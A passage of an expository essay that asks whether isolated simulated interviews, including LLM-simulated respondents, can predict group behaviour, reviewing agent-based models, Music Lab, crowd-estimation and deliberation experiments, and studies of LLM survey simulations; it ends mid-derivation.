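These agents are not much like people. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell made theirs slightly richer in Sugarscape, a model they described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its agents live on a grid with two mountains of sugar, and they differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn per step. In each step, an agent looks along its row and column as far as it can see, moves to the free square with the most sugar, and collects the sugar there. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. Sugar grows back at a fixed rate.

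Wealth starts out fairly evenly spread and becomes very unequal, with many poor agents and a few rich ones, even though inequality was not written into the movement rule. It comes from differences in eyesight and appetite, luck in the starting position, and agents on rich squares keeping others off them. Epstein and Axtell then added a second good, spice, and let neighbours barter. Average prices came close to the level that textbook economics predicts when agents lived forever and had fixed tastes, but prices stayed scattered when agents died, had children and changed their tastes.

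Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder instead removed nearly everything from the individual. Their paper *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) compares human traders with programs that bid at random. Every buyer had a private value for each unit, and every seller had a cost. They traded in a double auction, where anyone can post a bid or an offer at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an offer. Gode and Sunder measured success by efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible.

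Across five markets, human traders achieved about 98% of the possible gains from trade on average. Unrestricted random traders averaged 78%, and got less than 50% in the worst market. Gode and Sunder then forbade the random traders to trade at a loss, so a buyer who valued a unit at 100 bid a random amount up to 100. These traders averaged about 99%, even though they had no memory or strategy and did not try to make a profit.

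Most of this is easy to explain. When nobody can trade at a loss, every deal adds to the total profit. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs can also accept the widest range of prices, so they tend to find partners first, and their trades add the most profit.

So simulating each trader's personality in detail would not have helped predict how efficient this market would be. Other questions about the same market do need better models of the traders. Profits among the random traders were distributed less closely to what theory predicts than profits among the humans. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' prices settle near the theoretical level only for certain shapes of supply and demand, whereas human traders' prices do so in a wider range of markets.

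Segregation also seems not to depend much on realistic agents. Wu and colleagues cite an LLM version of Schelling's model that produced segregated societies too, although its agents were rather alike and followed simple instructions. They conclude that some collective patterns are not very sensitive to flaws in the individuals. At the other extreme, the outcome of Granovetter's riot can depend on one person's threshold. A modeller can find out which kind of case she has by replacing her careful agents with crude ones and rerunning the model. If the outcome hardly changes, she can't credit it to the realism of the agents, and if it changes a lot, she needs good evidence about individuals.

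### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein made this way of working a standard for explanation. In his view, to explain how a social pattern arises, a researcher has to put a population of different individuals in a suitable setting, let them interact by simple local rules, and see the pattern grow. The theories of revolution that Coleman criticised would fail this test.

Growing a pattern in a simulation does not show that it arose the same way in the world, as Epstein acknowledged. The split town in the example above would look much the same if every resident had insisted on living only among their own type, or if landlords had kept the types apart. Schelling listed organised discrimination and income differences as causes of real segregation, but set them aside to study individual preferences. His model shows that mild preferences are enough to segregate a town, but not that they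 segregated Chicago. Similarly, opinions can split into two camps because of a confidence limit, because people shift their opinions away from views they dislike, or because two newspapers have separate readers who never talk to one another. In the last case, isolated interviews would predict the camps correctly.

Epstein's remedy was to compare the competing rules with evidence about individuals. If two rules both produce two camps, a researcher can follow people over time and see whether their opinions stay put or move further away when they meet someone with a distant opinion. Many modellers don't have the data for this comparison, and the rules are often so abstract that it is hard to say how to measure them. For instance, it is unclear what a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 would be.

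### Language models in place of rules

Many modellers hoped that LLMs would solve this problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons. A classical model reduces an opinion to one number, the modeller has to invent the rule, and a small mistake in the rule can completely change the group result. An LLM has learned from a vast amount of text by real people. It can respond to an argument the modeller never thought of, and the modeller can instruct it in ordinary English, which anyone can read and criticise.

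Simple hand-written rules have advantages that are easy to lose, though. *Too Human to Model* compares LLM agents with the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread. In each period, a person who hasn't adopted the product does so either with a fixed probability $p$, which represents advertising, or with a probability equal to $q$ times the share of their neighbours who have adopted. Raising $p$ speeds up the early stage and raising $q$ makes the later rise steeper, so a modeller can see what each kind of influence does. With agents who converse, she has to decide how many turns a conversation lasts, stop the agents drifting into small talk, and build them a memory. Each of these adds a rule, so she still makes up about as much as before, but her choices are now spread over prompts and code, where their effects are harder to trace.

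Ju and colleagues tested whether the English instructions work as they appear to. They asked 20 LLM agents to reproduce the Hegselmann–Krause model, whose correct output is known exactly. The topic was a free market versus a planned economy. Each agent had a short persona and an opinion from −5 to 5, which the program turned into a phrase such as "clearly in favor of". The agent wrote a post expressing that opinion, read its neighbours' posts, and wrote down its updated view. A final prompt had the model convert this view back into a number. The program chose which neighbours were within the confidence limit, so the agents only had to do the averaging.

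After some work on the prompts, the agents did fairly well. In four settings with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, their updated opinion was on the wrong side of the question in 9% to 16% of cases. The final prompt asked whether the post's leaning was 1, with −1 as the answer otherwise. When the researchers changed it to ask whether the leaning was 1 or −1, the error rate rose in every setting, from 15.5% to 18.4% in one and from 11.8% to 44.0% in another. Asking directly for a score from −5 to 5 gave errors of 48% to 58%. With Llama 3, just deleting line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts reduced the average distance from the correct opinion from 2.1 points to 1.2.

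The two rewordings affected only the step that reads a number off an agent's text, so they don't show that the agents responded differently to their neighbours. The problem is closer to a measurement error. But in a running simulation of this type, the number determines which neighbours an agent hears in the next round, so mistakes can accumulate. Ju and colleagues prevented this by resetting the opinions to the correct values before each round. A simulation with no reference model has no correct values to reset to, and its author might never learn that a different phrasing would have changed the outcome.

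Llama 2 and Llama 3 are old, and a current model would probably handle this conversion much better. But it would only be copying Hegselmann and Krause's formula more accurately, and nobody knows whether people average opinions that way. To find out how people respond to one another, researchers have to let some groups interact, keep others apart, and compare them.

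## What changes when real people stop deciding alone?

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Salganik and Watts (2009) argue in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that the only way to find out whether its success was inevitable would be to rerun history several times from the day of its release.

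*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors, many of them American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

The site put a fifth of its visitors into an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. These visitors decided alone, as simulated people do in one-on-one interviews. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. Visitors did not know about the worlds, and they learned about one another only from the counts.

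The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 independent visitors and about 700 in each world. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. In the first run, visitors to the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at that moment, compared with about 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

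The counts hardly changed how much music people took. In the second run, visitors to the worlds downloaded 1.4 songs each on average, and independent visitors downloaded 1.5. But the downloads in the worlds went to fewer songs. To measure this, write $m_i$ for song $i$'s market share (its fraction of all the downloads in a world), $\bar m$ for the average share and $S$ for the number of songs. The Gini coefficient is then

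$$G=\frac{1}{2S^2\bar m}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i-m_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two songs' market shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets everything. In the first run it was 0.24 among independent visitors and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second run it was 0.19 among independent visitors and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. With 48 songs, a Gini of 0.19 means that two songs picked at random differ on average by about 0.8 percentage points of market share, and a Gini of 0.5 means a difference of about 2 points.

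The researchers also measured how much a song's fate varied from world to world. Song $i$'s unpredictability, $u_i$, is the average gap between its market shares in two different worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|$$

Suppose there were only three worlds, and a song got 2% of the downloads in one, 3% in another and 5% in the third. The gaps between pairs of worlds are 1, 2 and 3 points, so the average gap, $u_i$, is 2 points. Averaging $u_i$ over all songs gives the unpredictability of the whole market.

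Worlds would differ somewhat even without any influence, because each has different visitors. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues split the 1,400 independent visitors at random into two halves, compared the songs' shares in the two halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two batches of 700 isolated simulated interviews would differ for the same reason. In both runs, the real worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did. They differed by about 50% more in the second run than in the first, although this increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

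The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable visitors, so knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not have explained these differences. The result is much like Granovetter's two crowds, but with real people and a mild influence, since visitors saw only a number next to each song's name.

### What the independent visitors could predict

Salganik and colleagues treated a song's share among independent visitors as a measure of its quality. The best songs by this measure never did very badly in the worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 among independent visitors but came first in one world and 40th in another. The shares of the best songs varied the most, so it was easier to predict a flop than a hit.

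Salganik and Watts calculated how much the independent condition would have helped a music executive forecast every song's market share in one of the worlds. They measured error as the sum of the gaps between forecast and actual shares, which can range from 0 to 2. In the second run, an executive who knew nothing and gave each of the 48 songs an equal share would have an expected error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent condition would reduce it by 16%, to 0.65.

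Separate answers from 1,400 real people in the right population removed about a sixth of the error. Simulated interviews that reproduced those answers perfectly would have done no better if the executive had used them the same way. He could probably improve on 16% by allowing for how influence tends to widen the gaps between songs, but he would still face eight different outcomes and couldn't tell which one he would get.

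The independent condition was much better at predicting a song's average success across all eight worlds, which rose strongly with the song's quality. Salganik and Watts speculate that this would also hold for an average over thousands of worlds. But a record company that releases an album once gets a single outcome, not the average.

They then repeated the second run with 2,930 people from an unrelated earlier study, who were older and more international. These visitors listened to about twice as many songs each, and this time the independent condition cut the forecasting error by 38%. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. Using a world from one population to forecast a world from the other barely changed the error, lowering it by 2% in one direction and raising it by 3% in the other.

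The three runs also suggest that the people and the website affected different things. When the researchers changed the page to sort songs by popularity, the songs' average ranks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.93), but the typical Gini rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50. When they changed the population, the Gini in the worlds stayed about the same, but the correlation between average ranks was only 0.52. If this holds more widely, a simulation needs accurate personas to predict which songs tend to win and an accurate model of the website to predict by how much. Salganik and Watts acknowledge that three runs are limited evidence. They also expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, which include the advertising, critics and friends that Music Lab left out.

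*Leading the Herd astray* (2008), a follow-up by the same two researchers, tests what happens when the counts are false. They inverted the songs' popularity, so that successful songs looked unsuccessful and vice versa, and let 12,207 participants continue from there. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded less music overall, so here influence changed the total as well as its distribution.

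*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a reason why good options can recover from low popularity. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, but if enough others choose what they think is best, the better option's count rises. Later visitors then have a reason to choose it too, and it can go from a small minority of choices to the most popular. This presumably depends on how many people ignore the counts.

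### Estimating a number together

Songs have no correct ranking, so we can't learn from Music Lab whether influence makes a group's judgement better or worse. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (198). The 144 participants, all students in Zurich, sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the six questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing of the others' estimates for the remaining two. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, not for agreeing.

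A crowd can be accurate even if its members aren't, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s estimate, $\bar x$ the average estimate and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$(\bar x-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 140. Their average is right, although each of them is wrong. After seeing one another's guesses, they move to 85, 95 and 120. The average is still 100, so the crowd is just as accurate, but each person is closer to the truth and the guesses are closer together.

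When participants in a Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues could see others' estimates, the diversity of their guesses fell sharply, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. (The calculation used logarithms because a few people guessed far too high.) The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and participants became more confident. A government that consulted such a group would find 12 people in confident agreement, and might not realise that much of the agreement came from seeing one another's answers.

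The equation implies that if diversity falls and the crowd's error doesn't change, the members have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, recounts that Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data and confirmed this. Becker also argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect the improvement in the crowd's accuracy that a standard model of influence predicts.

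Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017, which the same work describes. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Participants in the network conditions were in groups of 40. Each made a first estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In centralised ones, a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

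Diversity fell by 43% in the decentralised networks, much as in Zurich. But the error of the average estimate fell by 10%, and the average person's error fell by 23%. In the control group, the average person's error fell by only 3%, and the group average did not improve significantly.

Becker explains the improvement with a model from the statistician Morris DeGroot. If $B_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s estimate in round $t$ and $\bar B_{N_i,t}$ is the average estimate of the people she can see, then

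$$B_{i,t+1}=\alpha_i B_{i,t}+(1-\alpha_i)\bar B_{N_i,t}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight she gives to her own estimate. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people can see each other's guesses. One guesses 100 and has a weight of 0.9, and the other guesses 60 and has a weight of 0.5. They move to 96 and 80, so their average goes from 80 to 88. If their weights were equal, the average would stay at 80. In the experiment, people whose first estimates were more accurate did tend to revise them less, even allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' average. So their estimates counted for more.

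In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's first estimate. If it pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and if it pulled the other way, the error rose. Over all the trials, the error did not change reliably. A researcher who had interviewed all 40 people separately would have known every first estimate, but not whose mattered most.

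Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the network property that governs the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree that centralisation can be considered in isolation. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that a network's effect also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation.

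The Zurich question about murders shows why the spread matters. The median first guess was 170, but some very high guesses raised the average to 838. A typical participant who moves slightly towards 838 gets closer to the true figure of 198, but a large move takes her far past it.

### Talking in the same room

In Music Lab and the estimation experiments, people saw numbers on a screen without knowing whose they were. Influence is probably stronger in person, where a resident who stays away from the hospital march may have to explain herself to her neighbours. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in which people conformed to others' answers even when the exchange was anonymous, but significantly more when they could see one another.

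Face-to-face contact also changes what people have time to say. *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (Taylor, Berry and Block, 1958) compared groups of four Yale students with nominal groups, each made by pooling the ideas of four students who had worked alone and counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas. The study tested a claim by Alex Osborn, an advertising executive who promoted group brainstorming in the 1950s, that people think up far more ideas in a group than alone.

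Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, looked for the reason groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas aloud, and some had to wait whenever a light showed that another member was speaking. Those who had to wait produced only about half as many ideas as those who could speak freely, even when they could not hear the others. So most of the loss in ordinary groups probably comes from taking turns, and much less from laziness or fear of criticism. A simulation could easily leave this out, since nothing forces a program's agents to wait for one another. Pooling isolated interviews would be a good way to collect ideas, but it would overestimate how many a real meeting produces.

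In *Comparing Focus Groups and Individual Interviews*, Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to a focus group or an individual interview about how they look after their health. The individual interviews were better at producing a broad range of items when the men had to make lists. But the men were more likely to disclose several kinds of sensitive personal information in the focus groups, and some sensitive themes came up only there. Perhaps hearing another man mention an embarrassing problem makes it easier to mention one's own.

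Deliberative polls measure what discussion does to opinions. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, where they read balanced briefings, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. The researchers then survey the participants again, along with a control group who did not attend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2019 meeting in Texas of about 500 registered American voters. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions in the control group changed much less.

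This does not show that talking to other voters changed their minds, because they also received briefings and heard experts. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated some of these influences in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed expanding the local airport, already a well-known controversy, and sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about. The researchers randomly chose which topic each half of the participants discussed first and surveyed everyone between the two discussions. Discussion changed opinions only slightly on the airport and considerably more on tax sharing. It also made people's rankings of the tax options fit more closely on a single scale, which makes a voting cycle like the one over plans A, B and C less likely.

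### Average and spread

In some of these experiments, contact moved the average and could move it either way, depending on who held firm, who was at the centre, and what new information people received. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that groups are wiser or more foolish than their members. Even the direction of the effect can be hard to guess from studies of individuals. Salganik and Watts mention experiments in which estate agents valued a house more highly when they saw a higher asking price. In real auctions, though, a higher starting price can lead to a lower final price, probably because a low starting price attracts more bidders.

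The effect on spread is more consistent. Estimates within a group became more alike in Zurich and in Becker's networks, while the Music Lab worlds began alike and became very different from one another. A researcher who pools isolated answers is therefore likely to overestimate differences within a group and underestimate how much similar groups could differ from each other.

Contact mattered least where people had already made up their minds, as with the New Haven airport. Lorenz and colleagues found that influence did less harm when questions were easier and when people were more confident in their answers. This suggests adding one question to isolated interviews, asking how sure the person is. If most residents are certain whether they will join Saturday's march, adding up their separate answers may come close to the turnout, but the total is much less reliable if most are unsure.

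## What can isolated simulated interviews predict?

If most people in a group have already made up their minds, a researcher can roughly predict what the group will do by adding up their separate answers, provided the answers are right. Park and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of whether a language model can supply the right answers. Besides the two-hour interview, their 1,052 participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these measures.

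The researchers asked the questions twice because people's answers are not always consistent. Participants gave the same answer to a GSS question both times in 79.5% of cases, so it would be odd to expect a simulation to do much better.

### How close a simulation gets to one person

Random guessing would have matched participants' answers to the 150 GSS questions 35% of the time, and giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts scored barely higher, at 60.4%, and those given a short self-description did no better. Accuracy was 69.4% with the interview transcript, 69.3% with the participant's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. The 72.8% score is about two thirds of the way from the most-common-answer score to the retest score.

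Some of this came from looking answers up and some from inference. The transcripts contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the transcripts contained some basis for a guess. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might be nearly as good, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

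Simulations given more information about a person also resembled that person more closely. For 200 participants, the researchers compared each simulation with the participant and with a generic simulation that had no information about the participant. The demographic version agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the participant on only 61%. The version with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the participant on 73%.

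An ordinary statistical model did about as well. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6%, but they can only predict a question that many people have already answered. The prompted language model did not need those answers, and this is the best argument for the method. A researcher who has interviewed people once, at $60 each in this study, can put new questions to their simulations afterwards. (The GSS is old and public, though, so the model had probably learned a good deal about how Americans answer it. A really new question would be a harder test.)

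### Eight ways for a simulated sample to go wrong

A model can predict most individuals' answers correctly and still misrepresent the population. If 70% of residents oppose closing the hospital and the model answers "oppose" for everybody, it is right about 70% of them, but the simulated town is unanimous. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had noticed in simulated samples.

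| Distortion | Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance from the real average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety | Standard deviation relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers | Earth mover's distance, in answer-option steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
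| Answers too closely linked | Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Attitudes on a single scale | Share of variation that one scale captures | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Median ratio of simulated to real effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
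| Hyper-rationality | Closeness to the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The earth mover's distance is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the real distribution. Suppose half the residents rate the closure 2 out of 5 and half rate it 4, while every simulated resident rates it 3. The simulated average is correct, but every answer has to move one point, so the distance is 1.

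The measures of linked answers show that simulated people are also too consistent. Real people hold odd combinations of views, such as being conservative and wanting higher taxes on the rich. The single scale that best summarises attitudes captured only 14% of the variation in participants' answers, but 43% in the demographic simulations, as if a person's position from left to right determined much of what they thought.

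Interviews and survey answers closed these gaps by a median of 53.5% and eliminated none of them. The remaining gaps could matter a lot for a crowd. In Granovetter's example, reducing the standard deviation of thresholds from 13 to 12 was enough to stall the riot, and a simulation that reproduced 87% of the real spread would fall further short than that. The spread of thresholds may not shrink by the same proportion as the spread of GSS attitudes, but a gap that looks small in a survey can change the outcome when there is feedback. Simulating more people would not help, because instances that share weights also tend to share errors.

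*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults when it simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and asked them about saving for retirement. One version of each person had seven demographic facts, and the other had about 175 survey answers. With demographics alone, the answers clustered too closely around the average. The simulated people also made too few mistakes on finance questions and answered "don't know" too rarely. The survey answers reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

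### Where richer data helped less

In the economic games, knowing more about a person did not make the simulations more accurate. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the simulated choice and the real one. The distance was 0.27 when the simulations used demographics and 0.29 when they used interviews and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

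The simulated players put too much weight on maximising their earnings. In the public goods game, a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she puts into the common pot, so someone who cares only about their own earnings contributes nothing. Many real people do contribute. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices made the simulated players too generous instead, and nearly all of them gave the same answer.

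Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate groups. The games were the closest thing to collective behaviour that the participants did, because a sensible choice in them depends on what one expects other players to do.

The experiments gave a mixed result. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to see different things, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Cohen's $d$ expresses it in standard deviations:

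$$d=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{treated}}-\bar Y_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers. Simulations from demographics produced effects that were 8.2 times too large, taking the median of the five experiments. With interviews and survey answers, they were still 4.9 times too large. Some of the error comes from $s$. If simulated answers vary only 70% as much as real ones, $d$ comes out about 1.4 times too large even when the model gets the difference between the groups exactly right. The rest has to come from simulated people reacting too strongly.

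A researcher who used such a simulation to plan a study would recruit far too few people. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of size $d$ is proportional to $1/d^2$, so if $d$ is 4.9 times too large, the study will have about 1/24 of the participants it needs.

The simulations put the five effects in roughly the right order of size. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92, but five is a small number to base a correlation on. One of the real effects was close to zero ($d=0.04$). For that effect, the demographic simulations produced a significant positive effect, the survey-based ones produced a significant negative effect, and the two versions that included interviews correctly produced no significant effect.

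### Forecasting many experiments

Much stronger evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026). The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The team then had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version of the materials, and compared the simulated answers between versions.

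The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time the model's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the results. In 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

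GPT-4, now an old model, matched human forecasters using only short descriptions of hypothetical people. This is the best single result in favour of isolated simulated interviews.

It also overestimated the effects, by a factor of around two according to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley. That is a smaller error than the factor of 4.9 in the Claude simulations, but that figure is a rough one, the median of five experiments, and the two studies may not have measured the overestimate in the same way. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, and that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

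Simulated interviews seem better suited to choosing between messages than to predicting how much good a message will do. A council with twenty draft leaflets could use a simulation to pick the best three, but it would still need to test those on real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

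A model can misjudge what people think and still predict what changes their answers, because errors that are the same in both groups cancel out. If the model overstates support for the closure by 12 points both among people who read the leaflet and among people who did not, it still gets the difference between the two groups right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) draws a parallel with experiments on convenience samples, such as volunteers recruited online. These people's opinions often differ from those of the general population, yet the experiments tend to find similar effects.

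A simulation can also give realistic answers and still be wrong about effects. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three models against an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how accurately the models predicted effects. Choosing the model or prompt that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects worse. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments with a combined 20,785 participants.

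Effects that depend on a second factor are harder to predict. A leaflet may persuade pensioners but not students. Statisticians call this an interaction, though the term does not refer to people influencing one another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. The replication also found significant effects where the original studies had found none. In the retirement study, the simulations based on demographics correctly linked savings to knowledge, risk tolerance and attention to the future, but only the simulations given survey answers reproduced how those traits combine.

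### What a polling firm found

The least favourable evidence comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared the answers of 2,000 people with those of simulations of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Pollsters and market researchers submitted the questions, which ranged from the state of democracy to whether the respondent could beat a velociraptor in a fight. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 14.5 points. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

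The prompts included each person's vote in 2024, so the model did well where opinion follows party. It missed by only 3.4 points on whether capitalism works for the average American, but by 30 points on whether people had personally received inadequate medical care, which has little to do with how they vote. When respondents could choose several answers, the model did so badly that the report leaves those questions out of its main analysis. One option that 40% of real respondents chose did not appear in any simulated response.

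Verasight then tried to build the best simulated poll it could, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). It drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models to give each one a likely party, ideology, past vote, view of their own finances and news source. It asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each answer. The simulated poll missed by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and by 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress, almost as close as a real poll of 1,000 people would get. The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a recent US military operation in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training data ended.

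Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse. The simulated people treated the research brief, which included an estimate of national opinion, as an instruction about how to answer, and their answers became more alike.

Morris and colleagues also found large errors within parties, including 13.8 points among Democrats, because the simulated Democrats and Republicans were not partisan enough. The demographic simulations of the GSS had the opposite problem, sorting people too strongly by ideology. A possible reason is that Verasight estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could produce combinations that are rare among real people. If so, the errors come partly from the firm's pipeline, and the result is weaker evidence about the language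 model.

Verasight's commercial interest in surveys does not make its numbers wrong. It published its prompts and its errors on each question, and academic researchers who don't sell surveys have found similar problems. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* describes five systematic distortions in digital twins, which are simulations of specific real people. In September 2026, Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* reported on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. The Verasight results also don't really conflict with the interview study, since Verasight did not have two-hour interviews to work with, and simulations based on demographics did badly in both.

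These results are not very encouraging for the town with the hospital. The closure is recent and local, it hasn't been polled extensively, and it probably divides people more by how far they live from the building than by party.

Other companies stand to gain from simulated respondents. According to Verasight's report, the pollster Gallup has begun research on them and other survey firms have launched products. The start-up Simile, which sells simulations of people, raised new funding in July 2026. Several of the researchers in the retirement study work for the insurer AXA. Buyers of simulations usually care about sales, elections or public reactions, which can depend on people talking to one another.

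### Participants who never meet

Nearly all the successes so far come from studies whose participants could not affect one another. A GSS interviewer questions people one at a time. Participants in a national survey experiment are strangers scattered across the country, and each reads the materials alone and answers straight away. In effect, the researchers compared isolated simulated interviews with isolated human ones.

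Experimenters deliberately keep participants apart because they can't measure what a message does to a person if people who saw it talk to people who didn't. Statisticians call it *interference* when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome.

Suppose the council writes a leaflet explaining that closing the hospital would pay for new ambulances. In a survey experiment, support for the closure is 30% among residents who have not seen the leaflet and 40% among those who have just read it. The leaflet seems to raise support by 10 points, so the council posts it to everybody. But some readers are nurses who know that the council cut the number of ambulance crews last year, and they tell their neighbours. If the news reaches three quarters of the town, and only 20% of the people who hear it support the closure, whether or not they read the leaflet, then support is 40% among the quarter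 who have not heard and 20% among the rest. That is 25% overall, 5 points lower than before the leaflet was posted.

A simulation that perfectly reproduced the survey experiment would have predicted 40%. Its answers would all be correct for people who had read a leaflet and spoken to nobody.

In symbols, let $w_i$ be 1 if resident $i$ receives the leaflet and 0 if not. The survey experiment estimates

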